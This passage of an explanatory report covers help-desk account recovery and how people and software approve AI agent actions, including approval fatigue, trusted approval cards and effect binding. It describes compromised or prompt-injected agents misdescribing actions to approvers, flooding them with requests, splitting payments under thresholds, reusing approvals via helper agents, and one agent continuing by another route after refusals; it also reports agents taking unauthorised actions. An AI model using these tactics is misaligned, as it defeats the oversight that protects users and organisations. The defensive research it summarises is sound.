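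Even the official rules have this gap. NIST grades logins at three levels, and the highest, AAL3, requires a key that nobody can copy off its hardware. To recover an account at the middle level, AAL2, the user must do one of the following:

- Provide two recovery codes from different sources, such as one he saved when he opened the account and one sent to his phone.
- Provide one recovery code and log in with another method that still works on the account.
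- Repeat the original identity check, if there was one.

The same rules apply at AAL3, except when the account's owner originally proved their identity at NIST's highest level, which includes an attended session on site. To recover the account, that owner must pass a biometric comparison with the sample taken at the session.

A user can recover many accounts protected by hardware keys with just two codes. A caller can't talk anyone into reading out a hardware key, but he might talk the account's owner into reading out both codes. Requiring two codes is therefore weaker protection than requiring the key, though it is stronger than requiring one code or an employee number.

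NIST partly makes up for this by requiring every recovery to trigger a message to the addresses on file, with clear instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. At AAL3, a letter must also go to the postal address. Notifications help the owner discover a theft, but attackers as fast as those who attacked Co-op would be using the account long before a letter arrived.

A better solution is to make account recovery rare. NIST tells organisations to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways of logging in. An employee who loses one key can then log in with the other and register a replacement, without asking the help desk to judge who he is. NIST requires a login at the appropriate level before anyone adds a new key, so this route doesn't lower the account's security. The second key costs money, and an employee who keeps both in the same bag can lose them together.

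Some passkeys sync to the user's other devices through a cloud account. A user who loses a phone still has the passkey, which prevents many calls to the help desk. But an attacker who recovers the cloud account may get the passkey too, so its security also depends on the cloud provider's support process. NIST doesn't accept synced passkeys at AAL3, and McWalters recommends passkeys that stay on a single device.

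A service can also refuse to restore access. IDPro gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost his password, MFA devices and backup codes loses the account for good. An employer can't permanently lock out its staff, but it could require an employee who has lost all three to appear in person, at least for accounts that can change other people's access.

### What official guidance tells help desks

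Official advice for help desks is much clearer on logins than on verifying callers. The FBI advisory recommends hardware keys, passkeys or similar cryptographic logins, along with continued training to help employees resist fraudulent calls. It describes help-desk impersonation in detail but gives no procedure for verifying a caller. For further measures, it refers readers to a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends that companies review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for powerful accounts.

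That is sensible, but it leaves the manager to decide what counts as a good check. NIST specifies how long a recovery code remains valid: ten minutes if sent by text, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the mainland United States. For a conversation with a support agent, it asks only for a documented risk analysis.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most detailed advice on verification is for phone companies that handle SIM swaps. Much of it would also suit help desks, which likewise decide whether to give a caller control of an account. The Board recommends that customers present two government-issued documents in person or strong credentials over video, and that only trained and trusted staff be able to make the swap. It also recommends an exceptions procedure for customers who can't provide identification, such as some victims of domestic violence. Companies need such procedures,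 but impostors can falsely claim to qualify for an exception.

### How good is the evidence?

Almost all the evidence on verification methods comes from case records, which leave out most of the successes. Lawsuits and parliamentary testimony document failures, so even a check that stops nearly every impostor could have a poor public record.

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked about successful defences, but it relied on volunteers. Of the 12 targeted organisations it contacted, six took part, four declined and two didn't reply. Those that resisted well may have been more willing to talk. The organisations with the strongest logins probably also had better monitoring and better-trained staff, so the logins may not fully explain their success.

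The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) argues that attacks in September 2023 reinforced the Board's findings. The attacks suggest that the weaknesses persisted, but showing that the recommended checks work would require comparing companies that adopted them with companies that didn't.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned different verification protocols to help desks and then placed impersonation calls. Lee and colleagues found large differences between phone companies' procedures, but the companies also had different staff and software.

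Login data offer a closer comparison. Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022) points to research by Google, which in 2019 published how often different checks stopped account takeover attempts. Texted codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks, prompts on the user's device 90% and security keys 100%. Questions such as where the user last logged in stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts.

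Google didn't assign these checks at random, and people who choose security keys are probably more careful than most. The figures are also several years old and cover logins, not phone calls. Still, they fit the Board's findings and how the technology works, so there is good reason to rank keys above prompts, and prompts above texted codes.

There is no comparable evidence for ranking callbacks, code words and video checks. A company with a large help desk could produce some by randomly assigning its workers to different protocols and having hired testers call all of them with the same stories. It would need to count both the impostors each protocol stopped and the genuine employees it turned away, because workers will find ways around a check that keeps locking out their colleagues.

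## How well do people judge requests that come from AI agents?

In most experiments, people judge requests from AI agents poorly. When researchers asked people to allow or deny an agent's actions, people approved anywhere from 24% to 86% of the bad requests. The range is wide partly because the experiments used different requests and participants. In the one experiment that varied what the screen showed, this also made a large difference.

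### How a runtime approval works

The AI model inside an agent can't run anything itself. It writes a tool call, and a separate program, called a harness, carries the call out. The harness can therefore stop and ask a person first. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to delete a folder.
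2. The harness compares the call with its settings, which may allow it, block it or require a person's decision.
3. If the settings require a decision, the harness holds the call and displays a prompt.
4. The person allows or denies the call. Some prompts also offer to allow similar calls from then on.
5. The harness runs the call or reports the refusal to the model, which then writes its next call.

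This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. How often a person sees a prompt depends on the product. Zhong and colleagues compared several coding agents and found that Google's Gemini CLI asked by default before changing files in the user's project, while Codex and Cursor did not.

The approval prompt often shows the command, which can be hard to read. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex then asked the user to approve a one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. Short commands can be even harder to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

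A refusal may cover less than the person intends. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a software developer who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way to do a task, but someone who denies access to a password file probably also means that the agent shouldn't get the password from somewhere else.

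### Approval fatigue

The largest experiment on these prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

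Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the later figure may also include more people who click through prompts without reading them, since they reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, though, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may already have had a habit of clicking "allow". They may also have cared less than usual, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, only a very large bias could have reduced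 careful reviewers to a score of 13.6%.

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often they find danger. But it does show that people who click through commands will object to a proposal when they understand it and have an opinion about it.

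Software practitioners describe similar habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

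Over three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, though, and people who skim requests don't know what they have missed. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that people often don't look more closely in practice, although practitioners working with their own files have more to lose.

Many tired users switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have run Claude Code without permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A company may therefore believe it has an approval step when some of its staff have removed it.

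Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports in which agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or researchers had found a way to make them do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. A few reports involved both problems. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the actual or demonstrated damage was permanent.

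The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about damage such as a wiped drive, not about approval prompts that prevented it. Users also don't bear most of the blame in these reports. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of them and mistakes by the model to 168.

People who turn off approval prompts don't always stop supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Interrupting can be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, whose edits appear on the screen and are often reversible, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may have gone by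 the time the accounts employee objects.

### Which information helps an approver

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen leads to better decisions. They compared four screens, including the plain prompt on which volunteers approved 55% of forbidden requests. Twenty volunteers used each screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them forbidden, which gave 960 decisions across the four screens.

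In the invoice example, the user has told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoice rows. The table lists what each screen would show the approver, along with the results for all the requests in the experiment.

| Screen | What the approver sees in the invoice example | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
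|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool, the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined consequence | The same facts as the full log, plus a sentence connecting the file to the raw rows | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

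The exact action alone doesn't reveal the problem with the invoices, which lies in an earlier step. That screen probably helped because a third of the forbidden requests were obviously wrong, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

The full log contains the answer in an entry showing that the agent selected raw rows, but the approver has to notice the entry and connect it to the attachment. The combined-consequence screen shows that connection. It quotes the user's restriction at the top, displays a statement just above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and highlights the steps that support this statement. It doesn't label the request a violation, so the approver still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

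Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the plainest screen to the fullest, and 22.5 points of that came from adding information. The benefit of organising the same information better is much less certain. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

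The volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the screens showed more information, so a little of the improvement may have come from rejecting requests more often. But approvals of forbidden requests fell about five times as much, which means the information mostly helped people tell legitimate requests from forbidden ones.

The fuller screen takes longer to read, however. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take an approver 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the plain prompt, and few people would keep that up every day. The fuller screen is therefore most useful for an approver who sees only a few important requests. The experiment was also easier than office work in one respect, because half the requests were forbidden, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. An accounts employee may go months without seeing a bad request.

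The volunteers saw only accurate statements about consequences. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind these statements missed 13 of 120 violations, though it flagged six of the 13 as uncertain. If the software misses a violation, the approver sees a clear screen that omits the crucial fact, and may trust it more than a messy log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose testing whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries. They also take the facts from a record of what the agent did, because a compromised agent could describe its own actions misleadingly.

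People can also check a lot of information and still miss a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others.

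The accounts employee could make the same mistake by carefully checking every detail of the supplier payment except whether finance had cleared it. A useful screen would show who recorded the clearance and when, or show that no record exists.

Zhong and colleagues suggest asking the user for a decision after the effects of an agent's actions are known. Their software holds the agent's changes to files in a temporary area, and the user reviews them before making them permanent, so the user doesn't have to guess what a command will do. On 112 routine tasks, this reduced the number of interruptions without lowering the agents' success rate. Those results don't show whether a person would spot one harmful change in a long list. The method also can't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password.

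### Do warnings help people notice a compromised agent?

With a prompt, the user at least knows that there is a decision to make. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested what people notice when an agent seems to be doing its job but an attacker has compromised it. They recruited 303 participants, most of them regular AI users, and each completed three of nine scenarios. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV altered an agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an AI travel agent inflated the price of one option to steer the user to a different seller.

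Participants saw one of three warnings: a single disclaimer at the start, a reminder next to every response, or a dialog that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable.

Among people who saw only the disclaimer, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", but only 2.7% could also describe what the attacker had done. The higher figure therefore includes people who had only a vague suspicion. That could be enough for an approver, who can refuse a request or call someone without knowing exactly what is wrong. But it is easy to talk people out of a vague suspicion. Some of the IRS employees in the auditors' test doubted the caller but still changed their passwords.

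Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it makes sense only as a share of completed tasks (47 of 549). They also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so it seems that more than a quarter of the people noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. That is still a poor result, but much better than 8.6%.

The more intrusive warnings worked better. People noticed something in 20.0% of tasks with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting dialog. The dialog also appears to have raised to 17.2% the share of people who could explain the attack. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the exact differences between the warnings are doubtful, but their ranking is believable. Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer remembered seeing it.

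The dialog helped most when participants could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6% to 40% for a badly written cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search. It rose only from 8% to 15% for the travel booking and from 9% to 15% for the email assistant. Only about 20 people saw each scenario with the dialog, so these figures are rough. They fit the results from the four approval screens, where people did better when they could see the relevant facts.

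This test favored the dialog, because the dialog appeared when the output was suspicious. A real product would have to detect the attack before it could warn anyone, and if it could detect attacks reliably, it could block the action instead. Even with this help, people reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the tasks.

Participants who saw the reminder or the dialog but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took these warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. A company that adds warnings to every request might make its staff feel safer without making them more careful.

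Technical skill gave no obvious protection. Experts who saw only the disclaimer noticed attacks in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other users. Li and colleagues argue that experts were worse at noticing attacks, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that a company shouldn't expect its IT staff to notice a compromised agent just because they understand computers.

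This experiment measured what people said afterwards, and nobody had to allow or deny a particular action. It is evidence that people overlook an agent's deception, but it can't be used to calculate an unsafe approval rate (the share of requests that should have been refused but were approved).

### Do rules written in advance help?

If people make poor decisions when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better deciding beforehand, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry.

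All of them supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three arrangements:

- One group approved or denied every action.
- Another group had an AI reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
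- The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. After adjustment, the difference was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The group with the AI reviewer blocked 54%, but its advantage over the group with rules was less certain.

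The rules did so little because most of them told the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, participants were asked about 199 and approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

That explains why the rules didn't help, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Some of this gap probably arises because people who chose "never" had already removed requests they would have refused. But this can't explain the whole gap, since 60% of all overreach in the group with rules went ahead, whether or not it led to a prompt.

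Perhaps participants assumed that a request that got past their rules was probably fine, or felt they had already been careful when writing the rules. Yan can't tell from this experiment. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the difference was similar among the original participants, at 25 points.

People did not always stick to their stated preferences either. In 56 cases, a rule the participant had written led to a prompt about something they had said, before the simulation, that the agent should never do. They approved 24 of those requests. Participants in all three groups also reported a high degree of control, so asking staff whether they feel in control is a bad way to test whether an approval step works.

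Not every approval was a mistake, though. The participants were deciding about their own imaginary money and messages, and some may have wanted cheap insurance. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was overreach only because the user hadn't asked for it.

An approver at a company usually has less freedom to change the plan than a private user does. If finance hasn't cleared a payment, the accounts employee can't make it legitimate by deciding that it seems reasonable. The company therefore has a stronger case for "never" rules, such as forbidding an agent from paying a supplier whose bank details changed that week. Yan tested only rules that people wrote for themselves in four broad categories, so the disappointing result doesn't count against narrow rules that a company sets and its employees can't override.

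### An agent that poses as a colleague

Agents also overreach in real use. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had authorised. In the experiments above, the agents misled people or exceeded their instructions while acting as agents. But none of those experiments tested an agent that claims to be a particular colleague or to have that colleague's approval, and few if any published experiments seem to have done so.

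The closest evidence comes from a game in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an AI system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then chatted by text with both the author and the AI, and had to pick the real person. Thirteen chose correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. With only 20 rounds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the experiment can't show whether people who know someone well are good or bad at spotting an AI copy.

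The game was easier than an approval step in that players knew one of the two was an impostor and could compare the impostor with the real person. An accounts employee gets one message and has no particular reason to doubt it. The game was harder in that it gave players a fixed topic to prevent them from asking about shared memories, which is how the Ferrari executive caught his caller. Nobody in the game asked for money or access, so it doesn't show what players would have approved.

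An agent's request could be more dangerous when it carries a colleague's name. In the experiment at Arizona State University, people were much more likely to fall for a call that claimed to be from a payroll office than one that claimed to be from the IRS. An agent inside the company's own software may seem even more like an insider. But a name also gives the approver someone to contact about the request.

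Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by adding a colleague's name to some requests at random, then counting the approvals and the calls. The experiment would need to run long enough for the approvers to get used to the requests, because someone who has just joined a study is probably more willing to call than someone who has already approved 50 payments that week.

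## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

Software can invalidate an approval as soon as anyone changes the recipient, the amount or any other detail of the action. This property, called effect binding, is one of two requirements that Kodathala and colleagues set for agent approvals in October 2026. The other is that a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, because otherwise it could approve its own requests.

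Many common approvals fail at least one half of this test:

- A user types "yes" in the agent's own chat. Anyone else who can write there can give the same answer. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested it, who wasn't the agent's owner.
- A request appears on the user's phone, but the agent wrote the text. The user approves a description, and the action behind it may be different.
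- The user enters a one-time code. The code contains no details of the action, so it would unlock a different action just as well.
- The user approves a whole task or session. The details of each action can still change afterwards.

### Where the idea comes from

European banks already have to tie approvals to individual payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a customer sends €500 to a supplier online, the bank must normally show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation calls this link between the code and the payment dynamic linking. The bank can accept each code only once and must protect what the customer sees on the screen from tampering.

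When a customer approves a batch of payments, these rules require the code to match the total and the list of payees, but they don't mention each payee's share. The code might therefore stay valid if someone moved money from one listed payee to another. An agent's actions can have many more details than a payment, and an attacker may be able to change any detail that the approval leaves out.

Digital signatures raised a related problem, which engineers summed up as "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because people don't see the bits that a signature covers, only what a program displays from them. The display and the signing device must therefore receive the same document, and whoever checks the signature later must see something with the same meaning, even if it looks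 different. For example, a poorly printed fax of an order is still valid as long as the text is complete and unambiguous.

Passkeys have this weakness too. They don't display what they sign, so the approver has to trust the page. Trusted rendering makes that trust more reasonable, because software that the requester can't influence generates what the approver sees from the action.

### The seven properties of a sound approval

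Kodathala and colleagues turn their test into seven properties, which the table gives in plain words.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent can't read, forge, answer or disguise the approval | The agent approves its own request |
| Effect binding | The action that runs is the one the approver's device signed | The recipient changes after the approval |
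| Single use | Each approval expires and works only once | One approval of an $80 payment sends $80 twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software writes the screen from the action, and two different actions never look the same | The approver reads a harmless description of a harmful action |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check whose device signed which action | After a loss, nobody can prove what the approver's device signed |
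| Limited permissions | "Allow similar" leaves open only the details that the approver agreed to leave open | Permission to email updates to a manager also works for a stranger |
| Flood resistance | The agent can make only a limited number of requests | The agent keeps asking until the approver gives in |

A company can't assume that its software has these properties. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits for building agents and could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partly, and four allowed the details to change between the approval and the action.

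The OpenAI Agents SDK was one of the three that passed, because it rejected a resumed task whose details no longer matched the approval. But binding an approval to an action doesn't automatically make it single-use, and the SDK was also one of five toolkits in which an approved action could run twice if the task went back to an earlier saved state.

The researchers could test seven of the mechanisms for flooding, and none of the seven limited the number of requests within a task. By their reading, none of the toolkits kept a signed record that an outsider could check. These findings apply to default settings, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

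### How one email passes through the reference design

Kodathala and colleagues also built their own design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), to see what the seven properties achieve together. Its main part is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every consequential tool call must pass through.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has compromised the agent, which adds a blind copy to the attacker's address. The agent describes the email accurately except that it leaves out the copy. The request then goes through these steps:

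1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway, with an explanation if it likes. Only the gateway can use the mail server, so the agent can't send the email directly.
2. The gateway puts the call in a standard form. For example, it changes email addresses to lower case, writes file locations out in full and rejects any argument that the email tool doesn't define.
3. The gateway computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole call. Changing one letter of the call gives a different digest, and there is no practical way to find another call with the same one.
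4. The gateway checks its policy, which can allow the call, deny it or require approval. A first-time recipient requires approval, so the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The user opens the approval card on a phone. The gateway has written the card from the stored call, so the title names both recipients and a warning line counts them. The agent's explanation sits in a separate box with the label "untrusted".
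6. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains the digest.
7. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, nothing runs.

The user should refuse at the fifth step, because the task named only one recipient. If the user misses the extra address and approves, the gateway will send the attacker a copy.

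Signing starts with a digest of the action, h = SHA-256(A), where A is the action's standard form and SHA-256 is a widely used fingerprinting function. The phone then signs c = SHA-256(label, h, id, n, g), where label marks this type of approval, id is the reference number, n is a random number used only for this request, and g is the digest of any "allow similar" permission. A signature on c therefore isn't valid for a different action, a different request or a broader permission.

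The gateway also has to write the card carefully, because some of the text on it comes from the agent. It makes invisible characters visible. It also shortens very long values and displays a warning that it has done so, so that padding can't push the important part off the screen. It keeps names the agent chose apart from the card's own labels, because otherwise an agent could name an argument "Verified" and the reader could mistake that for one of the card's labels.

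Kodathala and colleagues proved the main guarantees with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols against an attacker who can choose every request and see every reply. An action that needs approval can run only if the approver approved that action, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The approver decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the rightful owner can register the first passkey.
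- The page shows the card that matches what the phone signs.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. For example, if the approver relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the phone will sign the payment to the attacker.

### How much the trusted card helped

Effect binding worked as the theory predicts. The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials, including attacks that changed an action after the approval, reused an old approval or extended a permission to a new recipient. With a modelled approver who overlooks some details, these attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU.

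An agent that lies about its action is a harder problem, because the approver may approve the wrong action in the first place. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a prompt injection from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Each time, the agent described the attacker's action as the step the user was expecting. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when the approver saw the trusted card. The attacks that succeeded with the card used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

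The approver in this test was a program that compared the whole card with the task every time, which no person does. Kodathala and colleagues also modelled an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The trusted card made no difference for that approver, and attacks again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

A company that adopts such cards should probably leave out the agent's explanation, at least until someone has tested it on people. However, an approver may sometimes need an explanation to understand an unusual request.

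The experiments also suggest that a bank-style display shows too little for approving agents' actions. For the approver who overlooks some details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. An email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and the payee-and-amount screen showed neither.

In the last test, 15 language models from nine companies acted as approvers. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, such as an urgent but genuine request. The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. All 15 approved the email with the hidden copy when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

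Even an excellent approver would have approved that email, because its description showed nothing wrong. With the trusted card, the models did worst when a visible detail was wrong but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They still caught 88% of those attacks.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of this increase came from the test materials, which had placeholders where real messages would be. The models objected to a placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could also cause harmless actions to be refused if it displays a message in a form that the approver doesn't recognise.

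### What the design failed to stop

Flooding the approver with requests still worked against ASU 45% to 60% of the time, even though the gateway allowed only one open request per session and locked the agent out after three refusals. Without limits, flooding always worked. Each request the limits still allow is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. Someone who overlooks one harmful request in five has about a 49% chance of approving at least one of three.

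Moving the approval to a phone added no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer version had no "allow similar" option. This is a reason to prioritize effect binding and a readable card over a separate phone. However, the researchers never let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is the main danger a separate phone guards against. The phone also provides the signature that an outsider can check later.

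The "allow similar" option had mixed effects. When an attacker tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, the option cut the success rate from 20% to zero for the approver who overlooked details. For a careless approver, who often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one approval also covered later actions.

An approval also can't stop an action that never reaches the approver. In one scenario, the agent split $500 into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This worked every time unless the system kept a running total, which always stopped it. ASU's default policy requires another approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. European payment rules similarly exempt online payments of up to €30, but only while the payments since the last full check stay within €100 in total or five in number.

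No people took part in any of these tests, so the 3% and 98% can't be used to predict how an accounts department would do. Volunteers in the closest human study, by Hossain and colleagues, did much worse, still approving 43% of forbidden requests when they saw the exact action, although the action didn't always reveal the problem.

### When the action differs from the approval

Tying an approval to an exact tool call may not fix what the call does, because the same call can have different effects depending on the computer where it runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) classifies six ways an executed action can differ from the approved one and tests them in Claude Code, with no attacker present and the agent doing ordinary tasks.

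Wang also built an approval token, a code that ties an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time. The table shows how many test runs ended in a mismatch before and after Wang added the token. Tool mismatches have two rows because Wang tested two kinds.

| Type of mismatch | What differs from the approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
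| Scope | An approved command starts another program, which opens a file that the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved command triggers a script that adds further changes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Session | A permission from an earlier session still works | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool: another tool | The agent tries a tool that nobody approved | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
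| Tool: same name | The approved name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Delegation | A helper agent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Description | The description leaves out the file that the command affects | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In the argument mismatch, a developer approves one exact command that saves work to a project's history. The project has a script that automatically adds every edited file to each save, which Wang describes as a common convention. So the save includes private notes that the developer never meant to save. In eight of the nine cases, the agent ran the approved command unchanged.

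The token stopped the session and delegation mismatches because it compared the session and the agent with those in the approval. It couldn't stop most of the argument mismatches, or any of the scope mismatches, because everything it compared still matched the approval. Most of these results come from replaying recorded runs through the token's checks, but the token also blocked the session and delegation mismatches in six new runs.

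The counts are weak evidence of how often such mismatches happen in normal use, since Wang set up each situation to expose a particular gap in one product. Wang also decided what each approval should cover, and someone who clicks "always allow" may well want the permission to last into the next session. The 20 out of 20 in that row is therefore less alarming than it looks.

Still, the scope and argument results show that binding works better for some tools than for others. A tool that only pays a given amount to a given account has few hidden effects, so its arguments describe the action almost completely. But when a command runs a script, the gateway can't list in advance everything the script will do, although ASU displays a warning if the command contains a program of its own. For changes to files, it may be safer to hold the results for review, as Zhong and colleagues do, than to bind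 the command more tightly.

### How existing standards compare

An organisation doesn't have to build all this itself, because the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for purchases by AI agents, already includes most of what is needed to tie an approval to one exact action. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The merchant signs the contents of the basket, and the agent passes the signed contents to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on predictable code without a language model.

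The user then signs two documents, called mandates. One authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant, and the other authorises the payment and goes to the payment companies. Both contain a digest of the same basket, so the agent can't change the basket after the user signs. The mandates also serve as evidence in a dispute.

Because the mandates pass through several companies' systems, every system has to compute the digest the same way. If two systems wrote the same price differently, a genuine approval would fail verification. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, therefore requires one fixed form for the data, and notes that someone may need to verify a mandate months later.

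AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The user has therefore approved a range of purchases instead of one. Under the specification, the agent may not reuse the same limits for a second purchase unless the first was turned down. A compromised agent might ignore that rule, so the companies checking the purchase need their own records.

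AP2 rejected every binding attack that Kodathala and colleagues ran, but they found two weaknesses outside the signed mandates. A spending limit covered the total of several purchases only if the company using the protocol kept a running total. AP2's sample approval card also showed a name the merchant had chosen, while the signature covered the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same.

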